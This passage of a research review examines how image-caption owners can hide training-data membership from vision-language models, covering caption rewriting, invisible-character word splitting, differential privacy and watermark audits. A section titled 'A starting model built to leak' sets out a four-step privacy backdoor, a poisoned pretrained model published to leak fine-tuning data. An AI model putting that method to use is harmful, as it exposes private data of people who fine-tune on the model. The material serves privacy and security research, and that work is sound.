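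### Rewriting the caption

In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026) leave the image unchanged and use a language model to rewrite the caption. Their method, Natural Textual Unlearnable Examples, has a mild and a strong version. For photographs of Donald Trump, the mild version mentions both Trump and Joe Biden, and the strong version replaces Trump's name with Biden's.

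They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on a general caption collection plus some of these photographs, then asked it to identify Trump in 200 test photographs. The table shows the percentage it got right for different numbers of altered photographs.

| Training captions and images | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 70 |
| MEM | 98 | 96 | 83 | 70 | 72 |
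| Biden's name added | 93.5 | 94.5 | 91 | 84 | 63 |
| Trump's name replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 27 |
| Trump's name replaced, with image noise | 81.5 | 63.5 | 54.5 | 41.5 | 18 |

With 20 photographs, replacing the name reduced identification from 96.5% to 0%, while MEM reduced it only to 83%. In a second test with 11 celebrity pairs, the strong version reduced identification to 0% for ten pairs. It failed when the captions replaced Brad Pitt with Sandra Bullock. LLaVA was still right 51.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% without the alteration.

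Yi and colleagues say that the method introduces no factual misinformation. That can be true of the mild version. "Donald Trump, who lost to Joe Biden in 2020, waves to a crowd" is accurate and names both men. A caption can also be accurate without Trump's name, as in "The man who lost to Joe Biden in 2020 waves to a crowd". But the strong version is meant to make the model associate Trump's face with Biden's name, and Yi and colleagues call the altered examples "incorrect pairs". A caption that says Biden is in a photograph of Trump misinforms the reader, even if it sounds natural.

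The version that is hardest to defend as accurate also produces almost all of the effect. With 20 photographs, adding Biden's name lowered identification by only 5.5 points. For private people, a false name could harm someone else who has that name, since a model might later identify a stranger's photograph as a photograph of them.

The false name may not be necessary. Yi and colleagues report no test in which they removed Trump's name without replacing it. An owner could publish "a woman by the lake, the summer before she moved", which withholds Ilse's name without lying. If a model could connect her face with her name only through this photograph and caption, leaving the name out prevents the connection, but also keeps the name from readers.

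The strong version could reveal membership rather than hide it. If a model repeatedly identifies pictures of Trump as "Joe Biden", an attacker has good evidence that it trained on the altered captions.

### Whether both halves need protection

Zhao and colleagues argue that an owner must alter both the image and the text, because each carries information about the answer and a model can learn from whichever is left unaltered. Yi and colleagues found that replacing only the name worked far better than also adding noise to the image. The exception was with five photographs, where adding noise worked better and identification fell to 18%, compared with 27% without noise.

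Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from which text they alter. Zhao and colleagues leave the correct answer in the training data, so a model can still connect it with any clean part of the input. Yi and colleagues change the answer itself, so once Trump's name is removed, a clean photograph no longer helps the model learn it.

MMGuard and the rewritten captions also differ in purpose. MMGuard is meant to lower accuracy on a whole task, while the captions target one person's name. Replacing "Ilse" would not stop a model from learning what a lake looks like. To prevent that, the owner would have to protect the photograph.

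The same difference may explain why image noise interfered with the false name. With clean photographs, the model can fit "Biden" only by attaching it to Trump's face or surroundings. Noise gives it something else to attach the name to, which the test photographs lack. The results partly fit this explanation. As the number of noisy photographs rose from 5 to 100, giving the model more chances to learn the noise, its identification of Trump rose from 18% to 81.5%. But Yi and colleagues did not test the explanation, and they used only LLaVA-1.5.

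In Zhao and colleagues' results on the medical questions, altering both the image and the caption lowered accuracy little more than altering one, unless the attention term linked the two changes. Image noise alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, the trigger alone by 3.5, and the two together by 3.7. Adding the attention term increased the average drop to 5.5 points.

These studies don't settle whether an owner should alter the image, the caption or both to hide membership. Liu, Jia and colleagues measured retrieval, Zhao and colleagues task accuracy, and Yi and colleagues identification, and none of their main results is a membership AUC. Their methods also need many altered examples to make a model noticeably worse, but an owner who wants to hide one pair may have only that pair.

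A direct test would randomly divide one collection of pairs into members and non-members, then train the same captioning model with protection on the caption, the image, both or neither. Attacks on the image, the caption and the pair would each be run on the clean originals and again on the published versions, with non-members altered in the same way as members for the second run. Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence for word splitting covers only the caption, and adding unlearnable noise to the photograph could make its membership easier to detect.

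## The cost to model performance

A protected caption may give the trainer a worse model, make the page harder for visitors to use, and stop search engines and AI models from connecting the owner's work with its name. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on model performance for text, but for visitors and owners they measured little beyond page loading time.

They measured the trainer's cost as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss $L$ per token:

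$$\text{PPL}=e^{L}.$$

A perplexity of 38 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 38 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on medical conversations, protected 80% of them by word splitting, and tested the model on clean conversations it had not seen.

| Training | Perplexity on unseen texts | Loss on the training texts |
|---|---|---|
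| None | 65.4 | |
| No protection | 38.3 | 3.56 |
| Word splitting, $b=0.4$ | 46.8 | 3.10 |
| Word splitting, $b=1$ | 49.2 | 2.35 |

At the smaller budget, the model keeps about 63% of the improvement in loss from training, although only a fifth of its texts are unaltered. The last column shows that the model fits the training texts better when they contain more invisible characters, even though it predicts clean text worse. The better fit must be partly because the characters come from a small set and are easy to predict once the model has seen a few. A trainer who watched only the training loss would think that the most heavily altered data had produced the best model.

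### Deleting the texts instead

The gap between 38.3 and 49.2 overstates the harm that the protection does. Most of the gap comes from losing the value of the protected texts, which their owners meant to withhold. A trainer who respected that wish would have left the texts out and lost their value anyway, so the fair comparison is with a model trained after deleting them. Liu and colleagues made this comparison at $b=1$. The table shows how much protecting the texts and deleting them each add to the perplexity of a model trained on everything, unprotected.

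| Protected share | Deletion | Word splitting | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.173 | 0.258 | 0.085 |
| 10% | 0.544 | 0.785 | 0.241 |
| 50% | 3.781 | 4.311 | 0.530 |
| 80% | 8.622 | 10.905 | 2.283 |
| 100% | 27.062 | Worse than no training | |

The excess is the harm from including the altered texts in the training set. When they make up 5% of the set, the excess is about 0.2% of the model's perplexity. This could easily be chance, since Liu and colleagues report one figure per condition and no repeated runs. At 80%, the excess is about 5%. It is positive in every row, so the altered texts probably do some harm.

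The value of the altered texts for training also seems to depend on the budget. With 80% of the texts protected, deleting them gives a perplexity of 46.9 and splitting words at $b=0.4$ gives 46.8, so keeping the altered texts made almost no difference. At $b=1$, keeping them was slightly worse than deleting them. The two set-ups may also differ in the amount of training, because a smaller training set means fewer updates per pass.

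Word splitting gives about as much privacy as deletion. Deletion leaves no members to find, so an attack's AUC can differ from 0.5 only by chance. In these tests, the AUC ranged from 0.473 to 0.577 with deletion, for shares of 5% to 80%, and from 0.463 to 0.552 with word splitting.

The bottom row, where every caption is protected, could easily apply to a trainer who fine-tunes a model on one photographer's site, even though no owner will ever protect 100% of the web. Fine-tuning would then make the model worse. Liu and colleagues don't intend to degrade anyone's model, but in this case the protected captions would act much like unlearnable examples.

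### What visitors and owners give up

The effect on visitors depends on how the owner hides the added text. Liu and colleagues rate invisible characters as highly compatible with screen readers and hidden words as moderately compatible, but these ratings don't come from tests with people who use screen readers. They also say that pages with hidden words still work well at small budgets, such as those below 0.1. Most of their results for inserted words use a budget of 0.4, so the good evidence of protection is for a larger budget than they recommend for usability.

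A reader who copies "Laguna" split by an invisible character into a library catalogue also copies the character, and an exact search may then find nothing. The owner can easily fix this on their own site, because they know which characters they added and can strip them before building the search index. Outside search engines don't have that information.

The last drawback is hard to separate from the protection. A photographer may want an AI model to recognise the red lake in the llama picture as Laguna Colorada, and perhaps to name whoever took the picture. A model can do that only if it has learned those names somewhere, and word splitting is meant to stop it from learning them from this caption. Owners who want credit therefore need a model to learn the same words that other owners want to hide.

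### The missing caption scores

Liu and colleagues don't report how well the protected BLIP-2 writes captions, so the protection's effect on its performance is unknown. They protected only 10% of the captions, and the text results at that share suggest a small loss in performance. But perplexity on medical conversations is a poor guide to whether a model describes a photograph correctly.

Measuring how much protection reduces BLIP-2's performance would require three versions of the model: one trained on all 3,000 original image-caption pairs, one on only the 2,700 unprotected pairs, and one on all 3,000 pairs with 300 of them protected. Each version would caption the same unseen photographs. An evaluator could then compare the results with human captions, using a standard score such as CIDEr, which gives more weight to informative phrases than to common ones.

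A model could lose place names with little change in its overall score, so the evaluator should also count how often each model names the right place. This is easy because the collection records where each photograph was taken. The count should separate places that appear only in protected captions from places that other captions also mention. The defense is intended to affect only the first group, so a loss in the second would be damage to other people's contributions.

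The remaining danger is that the model writes the hidden material into its own captions. At a budget of 0.4 and a protected share of 10%, filler makes up $0.04/1.04$, or about 3.8%, of the caption tokens in training. A model that drew its words at random in the same proportions would write one filler word in 26. A model that always picks the most likely word would write far fewer, because each random word is rare. Invisible characters are a greater risk for this second model, because there are only a few of them and each appears often. The output would look normal, but a search for "Laguna" would miss it. Liu and colleagues advise trainers to filter these characters out of a model's output.

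### Varied captions and noise in CLIP

Trainers have more options than data owners, and some of those options seem to improve the model. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP models for 100 passes over MS COCO and measured memorisation with CLIPMem, which compares models trained with and without a given image-caption pair. To measure performance, they froze the image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its outputs to recognise ImageNet's classes.

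| Change to the training | Memorisation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five captions per image | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| Five generated images per caption | 0.424 | 64.6% |
| Five generated images and five captions | 0.417 | 64.8% |
| Noise of 0.15 on the text vector | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| Noise of 0.30 on the text vector | 0.447 | 61.5% |
| Noise of 1.00 on the text vector | 0.504 | 51.9% |

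The noise is normally distributed, with the standard deviation shown, and is added to the caption's vector just before the model compares it with the image's. A little noise improves both numbers, but a standard deviation of 0.30 or more makes both worse. The gain from extra captions depends on using all five equally often. When training picked one at random each time, accuracy was 62.4%, no better than with a single caption. The captions need not come from people, since five written by GPT-3.5 gave 0.411 and 64.5%.

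Wang and colleagues conclude that text matters more than images. Ordinary CLIP training already crops each picture differently on every pass, but it repeats the caption word for word. If the caption is vague or wrong, the model trains on the same bad match 100 times and can fit it only by memorizing it. This explanation is sensible, but the comparison of captions with images hardly supports it. Training with five captions gave almost the same results as training with five images, and Wang and colleagues removed 6,000 badly matched pairs before the image run, which could have improved its results. The result for text noise is better evidence, though it would be stronger if compared with a run that added the same noise to the image vectors.

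The reduction in memorisation is also small, about 6% at best, and CLIPMem scores are hard to compare between models. For the ten most memorised pairs, using five captions equally lowered the average score only from 0.792 to 0.790. These changes are worth making for accuracy, but they would do almost nothing to protect the owner of an unusual caption.

Removing memorised pairs altogether helped up to a point. Taking out the 100 most memorised pairs raised accuracy more than taking out 100 random ones, but somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, random removal became less harmful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first pairs removed have wrong captions, which hurt the model, while later ones are correct but unusual and help it learn about rare things. They checked this on an ordinary image classifier with 200 deliberately wrong labels, and accuracy peaked after roughly 200 removals. Forgetting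 mistakes therefore doesn't harm the model, but forgetting rare, accurate examples does, and these usually include personal photographs with good captions.

### Smoothing a captioning model

Amebley and Dibbo (2025), in *Are Neuro-Inspired Multi-Modal Vision-Language Models Resilient to Membership Inference Privacy Leakage?*, tried a different change on models that write captions. They added a term to the captioning loss:

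$$L_\tau = L_{\text{cap}}-\tau\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(C_i,C_i').$$

Here $C_i$ is a map of the model's internal features, $C_i'$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the term. The loss is lower when each map resembles its blurred copy, so training pushes neighbouring features to respond similarly. This smoothing is intended to make the model retain less detail from individual photographs.

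The attacker sees only the caption the model writes and measures how close it is to the true one. The table gives the results for BLIP. The last two columns show how closely the model's captions for unseen images match the true captions, first in meaning and then in shared word pairs.

| Collection | $\tau$ | Attack AUC | Similarity in meaning | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0 | 0.940 | 0.663 | 0.171 |
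| COCO | 2 | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.380 |
| COCO | 3 | 0.635 | 0.687 | 0.312 |
| CC3M | 0 | 0.842 | 0.522 | 0.110 |
| CC3M | 2 | 0.854 | 0.519 | 0.113 |
| CC3M | 3 | 0.765 | 0.450 | 0.075 |
| NoCaps | 0 | 0.817 | 0.629 | 0.141 |
| NoCaps | 2 | 0.874 | 0.630 | 0.141 |
| NoCaps | 3 | 0.726 | 0.488 | 0.099 |

Amebley and Dibbo emphasise COCO, where the attack weakens and the captions improve. On the other two collections, the middle setting preserves caption quality but slightly strengthens the attack. The strongest setting weakens the attack, but the captions lose about 30% of their word-pair overlap, an ordinary trade-off between privacy and quality.

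Even the COCO result is doubtful. Adding a smoothing term would not normally more than double the overlap on unseen images, so the unsmoothed model may have trained badly. Amebley and Dibbo call that model fine-tuned in one place and the standard pretrained model in another. Each collection had only 400 members, a fifth of which they held out for validation, and the AUCs have standard deviations of 10 to 19 points.

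The strongest evidence for the method comes from PaliGemma 2. With $\tau=3$, its captions were closer in meaning to the true ones on all three collections, and the AUC was 0.03 to 0.06 lower. For ViT-GPT2 on COCO, the AUC fell from 0.555 to 0.294, which Amebley and Dibbo count as better privacy. But an attacker who reversed the score would get an AUC of 0.706, so the smoothed model may leak more.

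### Training with a privacy budget

Unlike these changes, differential privacy comes with a guarantee. Trainers usually implement it by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adding random noise to the sum. The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that any one example can contribute. The definition of differential privacy limits an attack's true positive rate to at most $e^\epsilon$ times its false positive rate, plus $\delta$. At a 1% false positive rate, an attack can therefore identify at most about 2.7% of members when $\epsilon=1$. The limit is no longer useful at $\epsilon=8$, although in practice attacks often fail at much larger values of $\epsilon$.

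Clipping each pair's gradient works for a captioning loss, where each pair has its own gradient, but not for a matching loss, where every pair serves as a wrong answer for all the others in its batch. In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain that adding one pair to a batch of $B$ can shift the sum of the clipped gradients by up to $(2B+1)C$, where $C$ is the clipping limit. With 8,192 pairs, this is more than 16,000 times $C$, and the noise needed to hide such a shift is much larger than the signal. DP-CLIP, an earlier method from *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (2023), clips the gradient of the whole batch instead. This limits the shift from one pair to $2C$, but it also limits the signal to $C$, however large the batch is.

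Li, Gong and colleagues split the batch into 512 groups of about 16 pairs, compare pairs only within their group, and clip each group separately. One pair still shifts the sum by at most $2C$, while the signal can add up over 512 groups. The drawback is that the model compares each image with about 15 wrong captions instead of thousands. They started from a pretrained CLIP model and measured how often it ranked the right caption among its top ten for an image.

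| Collection | Before training | DP-CLIP, $\epsilon=1$ | Grouped, $\epsilon=1$ | Grouped, $\epsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDES (pedestrians) | 15.5% | 15.1% | 55.8% | 65.9% |
| RSTPReid (pedestrians) | 15.3% | 15.4% | 25.9% | 38.0% |
| Fashion | 3.5% | 3.1% | 11.9% | 26.3% |
| ROCO (medical images) | 20.5% | 18.4% | 23.2% | 37.5% |

At $\epsilon=1$, the model learned nothing useful with the older method. Grouping makes private training worthwhile, but reducing the privacy budget $\epsilon$ from 10 to 1 still lowers performance by 10 to 14 points. In a separate attack test, private training cut the attack's true positive rate, at a 1% false positive rate, from 65.2% to 0% on RSTPReid and from 10.4% to 2.6% on PEDES. The privacy guarantee covers one image-caption pair, so for an owner with ten pairs in the training data, a budget of 1 becomes 10.

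For models that generate text, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Priv Pruning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model with and without privacy. They compared the standard method with their own, which discards or merges less important parts of the image and skips updates where the noisy gradient is small. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Standard, $\epsilon=1$ | Standard, no privacy | Pruned, $\epsilon=1$ | Pruned, no privacy |
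|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 81.5 | 81.1 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| TextVQA | 34.5 | 34.9 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| GQA | 38.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| VQA-RAD | 47.3 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| MME-RealWorld | 35.4 | 44.5 | 44.0 | 42.2 |

Adding privacy protection lowers accuracy by a point or less in nearly every comparison. The exception is the standard method on MME-RealWorld, a set of hard questions about high-resolution images, where accuracy drops nine points. Wei and colleagues give no error bars, and accuracy doesn't always rise with the privacy budget. On ScienceQA, the standard method scored 78.8% at $\epsilon=3$, below its score at the stricter $\epsilon=1$, so differences of two or three points mean little.

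All five tasks are question answering. Wei and colleagues also trained on medical image captions, but used that test to measure leakage, not caption quality. *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* set the first baselines for private captioning, using BLIP and photographs taken by blind people, but evaluated the model with a contrastive loss, which measures how well it matches captions to images rather than how well it writes them. The trade-off between privacy and quality for captions with names and places is therefore as unclear for differential privacy as for ExpShield.

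### Whether privacy has to cost performance

Privacy defenses did little or no harm to performance when the model had been overfitting. Wang and colleagues repeated the same captions 100 times, so almost anything that broke the repetition was likely to help. Clipping can help for a related reason, because it stops a few unusual examples from dominating an update. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) studies image classifiers that keep adjusting to new images after training. Clipping alone raised their accuracy, and some private versions were more accurate than the non-private ones even with the added noise.

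Starting from a good model also reduces the loss in performance. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024) reports a best ImageNet accuracy of 39.2% for private training from scratch at $\epsilon=8$, compared with 88% or more without privacy. Fine-tuning requires much less learning and can leave most of the model unchanged. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains only 263,424 parameters of a medical matching model, at $\epsilon=2$, and freezes both encoders. The guarantee then covers only those parameters, so it doesn't extend to records that may have been used earlier to train the encoders.

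The results for text-only models are mixed. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) found that cutting the privacy budget from 8 to 1 changed accuracy on mathematics problems by only about half a point, which could be chance. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that differential privacy made models less useful, by an amount that varied greatly with the fine-tuning method. According to *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), low-rank adaptation protects sensitive data without added noise. That can't be a general rule, because Liu and colleagues trained BLIP-2 with low-rank adaptation and the attack on its unprotected captions was almost perfect.

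A model can learn a skill such as solving equations, or answering in the expected format, without depending much on any one example, because thousands of examples demonstrate it. Differential privacy makes it much harder to learn a fact that appears in a single caption. Suppose that a model trained without the llama caption has a 1% chance of naming Laguna Colorada when given the photograph. Under differential privacy with $\epsilon=1$, training on the caption can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus $\delta$. No training method can avoid this limit, because if the model reliably named the lake, an observer could tell that the caption was in its training data. If fifty other travellers have captioned pictures of the same lake, the model can learn the name from their captions, and hiding one caption barely affects its performance.

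## Data cleaning, informed attackers and other people's data

With word splitting at a budget of 0.4, the best of four attacks on whole BLIP-2 captions had an AUC of 0.535, close to guessing. An owner can conclude from this that a protected caption is safe only by assuming that the hidden characters survive until training, that attackers will use scores like the four tested, and that they will have the clean caption rather than the published one.

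### How easily a trainer can strip the protection

Liu and colleagues tested whether a trainer could pick out protected texts by their perplexity or their embeddings. At a large budget, such a filter may discard the whole text, which suits the owner. They report that at a budget of around 0.1, protected and unprotected texts are too similar on both measures to tell apart.

This is a reasonable test for hidden words, but it is of little use for evaluating word splitting. Searching for the zero-width space character finds every one inside an English word, so perplexity isn't needed.

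The work of stripping grows only in proportion to the length of the text, as does the work of splitting the text into tokens, which the trainer has to do anyway. Liu and colleagues claim that stripping is expensive because a program may have to check hundreds of billions of tokens. But at about four bytes each, 300 billion tokens take up 1.2 terabytes, which a program that processes a gigabyte per second would finish in 20 minutes. Hidden words are harder to remove, because any ordinary word could be filler. A crawler could instead read the text from a picture of the page, but Liu and colleagues estimate that this costs 100 to 300 times as much as extracting it from the page's code.

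In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues concede that a trainer could remove every known special character. They think trainers would rather discard the marked texts, because that avoids legal trouble and keeps the data clean. But the trainer has to search for the characters either way, and deleting only the characters lets the trainer keep the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, whose watermarks also consist of invisible characters, calls its method "inherently brittle" against anyone who strips them. *LexiMark* (2025) raises a similar objection to watermarks made of lookalike letters, which a trainer can replace with the normal ones.

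Ordinary cleaning seems to remove few invisible characters. The provenance study ran 130 of them through reconstructions of six public text-cleaning pipelines. Five removed none, and the sixth, from a collection called the Pile, removed seven. All 130 survived posting on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn, although the last two converted some into escape codes in the page source. But PDF files preserved at most 20.

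*Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning scanned books, describes removing the zero-width space as common practice. The purpose is to correct scanning software, which inserts the character by mistake, rather than to defeat protection. An owner could use other characters, but a trainer could just as easily extend the rule to cover them. Persian and some emoji need the zero-width joiner or non-joiner, but a rule can keep them there and still delete them between Latin letters.

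Liu and colleagues answer that even 1% of surviving material lowers the risk, citing their tests at a budget of 0.01. In those tests, however, the owner chose where to put the material. A cleaning rule deletes every copy of the characters on its list, so if the owner used only those characters, the model trains on the original caption.

### From web page to training caption

The six pipelines were for text. Captions go through further steps, and some of them replace the owner's words altogether.

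Open collections of web captions come largely from alt text or the text around a picture, according to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a scientific vision-language model. Copying alt text should preserve both the wording and any invisible characters, but later cleaning may not. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how the makers of Conceptual Captions replaced specific terms with more general ones, partly to remove personal information. "Laguna Colorada" might become "lake", which would protect the owner better than splitting the name with an invisible character. Splitting could even prevent the replacement if the software failed to recognise the altered name.

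Many trainers then score how well each caption matches its picture, usually with CLIP. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping original pairs with high scores, for example above 0.9, and using other models to write new captions for poorly matched images. Broken words probably lower a caption's score, so trainers may be more likely to discard or rewrite protected captions. No one seems to have measured this for ExpShield.

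Rewriting captions is now widespread. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) call rewritten captions standard for training image generators, and they released captions for about 490 million images. Vision-language models learn from rewritten captions too. The training data in *FineViT* (2026) includes 1.56 billion samples with new captions, each written by one of three models chosen at random, and *Mage-VL* (2026) replaces short alt text with long descriptions.

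What happens to a name depends on whether the rewriting model receives the original caption. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), it receives only the picture, so nothing of the owner's caption survives, altered or not. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also receives the original text, so word splitting may not protect the name. A capable model can probably read "La·guna" despite the hidden character, and may then write "Laguna Colorada" in the new caption. An attack on the original caption may then fail because the exact wording is gone, but the new model still trains on the name the owner tried to protect.

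Names can also get back into captions through text in the image. The captioning models in *LLaDA-Image* and *Mage-VL* transcribe visible text, so if a photographer prints "Ilse, August 2004" across a photograph, those words may enter the training caption with no protection.

| Step | Hidden characters | Owner's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Copying alt text | Kept | Kept |
| Deleting invisible characters | Removed | Restored to the clean original |
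| Replacing names with general terms | May prevent the replacement | Partly lost |
| Filtering by similarity | Kept if the pair passes | Kept, or lost with the pair |
| Rewriting from the picture and old caption | Probably removed | Changed, but names may survive |
| Rewriting from the picture alone | Removed | Lost |

About half of one model's roughly 340 million caption examples still have their raw captions, based on the sources listed in *MindVL* (2025). About 84% of the captions labelled Chinese are raw, compared with about 23% of the English ones, so a protected caption in Chinese would have had a much better chance of reaching this model unchanged.

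An owner therefore cannot count on the alteration reaching a model trained on a large web collection. It is more likely to survive when someone downloads a few thousand captions and fine-tunes on them directly, which is the situation the BLIP-2 experiment simulates. Altering the image as well would not remove the problem, since MMGuard also lost much of its effect when a trainer cleaned both images and text.

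### A starting model built to leak

Most people who train a model begin with one that somebody else has published. An attacker can exploit this with a privacy backdoor, a starting model prepared to leak what a trainer teaches it next:

1. The attacker takes an open model and trains it further on data similar to what the victim is likely to use.
2. The attacker publishes the result as an ordinary starting model.
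3. The victim fine-tunes it on their own collection.
4. The attacker queries the finished model and compares its loss on a text with that of the starting model.

The extra training teaches the model the general style of such texts in advance. Fine-tuning can then improve the model mainly by teaching it the details of individual texts, which membership attacks rely on. The attacker also knows exactly which model the victim started from, which makes that model an excellent reference.

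Liu and colleagues prepared two text-only models in this way. On medical conversations, word splitting at a budget of 1 lowered the best attack's AUC on GPT-2 from 0.953 to 0.550. On news articles, the AUC for OPT-125M fell from 0.998 to 0.621 at the same budget. The GPT-2 test used only a few dozen protected pieces, so its 0.550 could easily be off by 0.1.

The results for OPT-125M show how much the choice of attack matters:

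| Attack on OPT-125M | No protection | Word splitting, $b=0.4$ | Word splitting, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against the starting model | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.621 |
| Loss | 0.642 | 0.518 | 0.498 |
| Min-K | 0.668 | 0.510 | 0.495 |
| Compression-normalised loss | 0.700 | 0.577 | 0.554 |

At a budget of 0.4, an auditor who used only the loss or Min-K would have found an AUC near 0.5 and concluded that the articles were safe. An attacker with the starting model would have had an AUC of 0.890 on the same articles. Even at a budget of 1, this attacker's AUC of 0.621 is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported true positive rates are consistent with 169 protected articles, and with an equal number of non-members, the standard error for an AUC of 0.5 would be about 0.03. An attacker with many articles by one owner could also combine the articles' scores.

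Liu and colleagues didn't run such a test on BLIP-2. Their attack on its captions used a good reference model, so the 0.535 isn't the result of a naive attack. But someone could first train a captioning model on thousands of travel photographs whose captions give places and dates. The model would then have learned the format of such captions before the victim's training began, and "Laguna Colorada" would be one of the few things left for it to learn from the llama picture. Nobody has reported whether word splitting would still hide the caption in that case.

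### Getting the text out

Some attackers want the text itself, not only proof of membership. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a language model would produce a given run of 10 or 20 protected tokens within up to 100,000 attempts, and compared it with the chance for ordinary GPT-2. Word splitting consistently reduced the trained model's advantage. With 80% of texts protected and fewer than 100 attempts, the advantage was close to zero.

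With word splitting, a model might instead produce the altered caption, which looks the same as the original to a reader. The output filter that Liu and colleagues recommend would change any leaked altered caption back to the original. They also recommend filtering what users type, which makes it harder to prompt the model with altered text.

### Further training

Trainers often keep training a model on new data. Earlier research had found that this can make the model leak secrets from the old data that it had stopped leaking, so a protection that works today might fail after an update. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on news articles, some of them protected, and then on a separate, clean dataset. The AUC of the attack with a reference model fell from 0.75 to 0.6 on articles protected by word splitting at a budget of 0.4, and fell less on unprotected articles.

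The result is reassuring about routine updates, but it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses new data to revive the old data, or a trainer who later finds a clean copy of the same article. An update also doesn't change copies of the earlier model that people have already downloaded, for which the AUC stays at 0.75.

### When the attacker has the published copy

All the AUCs for ExpShield come from attacks that score the clean original text, which the owner's page doesn't contain. Someone who scrapes the page, or copies a split caption from the screen, gets the altered text. Only someone who retypes the caption, or gets it from another source such as an email, has the clean version.

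The difference matters because the model may memorize the altered version very well, as Liu and colleagues found when they used their insertions as a watermark. The usual watermarking method, from *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), is to hide a random string in a text before publishing it, then later test whether a model predicts that string unusually well compared with random strings that nobody published. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the model had never trained on the string.

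These are the p-values for GPT-2 trained on medical conversations, when the test shows the model only the string and when it also supplies context:

| Hidden material | String alone | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced insertion | $7\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Random insertion | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $2\times10^{-22}$ |
| Targeted insertion | $3\times10^{-11}$ | $2\times10^{-292}$ |
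| Low-probability filler | $2\times10^{-87}$ | $4\times10^{-305}$ |
| Optimised filler | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $1\times10^{-233}$ |

The exponents of these p-values need some caution. For evenly spaced insertion, Liu and colleagues report a p-value of $7\times10^{-7}$ but a z-score of about −12.9, which under a normal distribution would give a p-value near $10^{-37}$. Perhaps they averaged the p-values over several strings. Either p-value clearly shows that the model had trained on the hidden material.

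Random words in a caption are strong evidence of membership because the model could not have learned to expect them from anything else. If a model gives each of five filler words in the llama caption a probability of 1 in 50,000 before training and 1 in 100 afterwards, the five together become $500^5$, or about 30 trillion, times more probable. In the earlier example, training on the clean caption made "Ilse" 20 times more probable, and an attacker still had to work out how much of that increase could have come from other data.

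The watermark test did not include word splitting, which gives the model less to memorise because the invisible characters come from a small set. With three possible characters and 23 gaps between letters, the five triggers in the llama caption still allow 364,500 combinations of splits, which is plenty for a watermark if the model remembers the right one.

Keeping the altered caption secret may not stop an attacker who has the clean caption and knows the method. The attacker can use GPT-2 to find the triggers, then try the possible splits one word at a time from left to right, keeping the most probable each time. This takes $3\times23=69$ trials, or 2,990 with 130 characters. The attacker would have to run the same search on known non-members for comparison, because picking the best of many scores raises the results for members and non-members alike. Low-probability filler is even more vulnerable,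 because GPT-2 determines both the words and their positions, so anyone who knows the budget and settings could reproduce them. These attacks are hypothetical, but they would take very little computation.

### Proof for the owner

An owner can run the same test. In the most convincing version, from *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, the owner receives, say, 100 random watermarks before publication, picks one at random and hides it in the documents, keeping the other 99 unused. The owner also records the choice in advance, so that nobody can claim it was made after seeing the results. Later the owner tests the model for all 100 watermarks. If the model never trained on the documents, the published watermark is no more likely than any other to rank first, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%.

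Each watermark in that study has two halves. The owner gives the model text containing the first half and checks whether it continues with the second, so the test doesn't need the model's probabilities. The test detected 29 of 30 watermarks, and unused watermarks produced no false match in more than 100,000 trials. But detection required tens of marked documents, each over 200 words long and repeating the watermark many times. With ten documents, the model rarely produced the second half. A single short caption can't hold such a watermark, though an owner with many captions could combine the scores from a test that uses probabilities.

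The service also has to accept the invisible characters. In the same study, the chatbots DeepSeek and Le Chat could repeat all 130 invisible characters typed into them, but ChatGPT repeated only 32. Liu and colleagues likewise need an interface that accepts their invisible characters in order to detect them. If a trainer follows their advice to filter invisible characters, an owner who used word splitting can no longer run the test from outside.

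Rewriting the text removes both the protection and the proof that a model trained on it. None of the watermarks survived when software paraphrased a document or translated it into another language and back. A positive result shows only that a model trained on the marked text, not how the trainer got it. The trainer might have bought the text from a site that had copied it.

Hidden material in a caption can make membership harder to detect for people who have the clean caption and easier for people who have the published one, including the owner. The owner therefore has to decide which attacker to defend against.

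### People who did not protect their data

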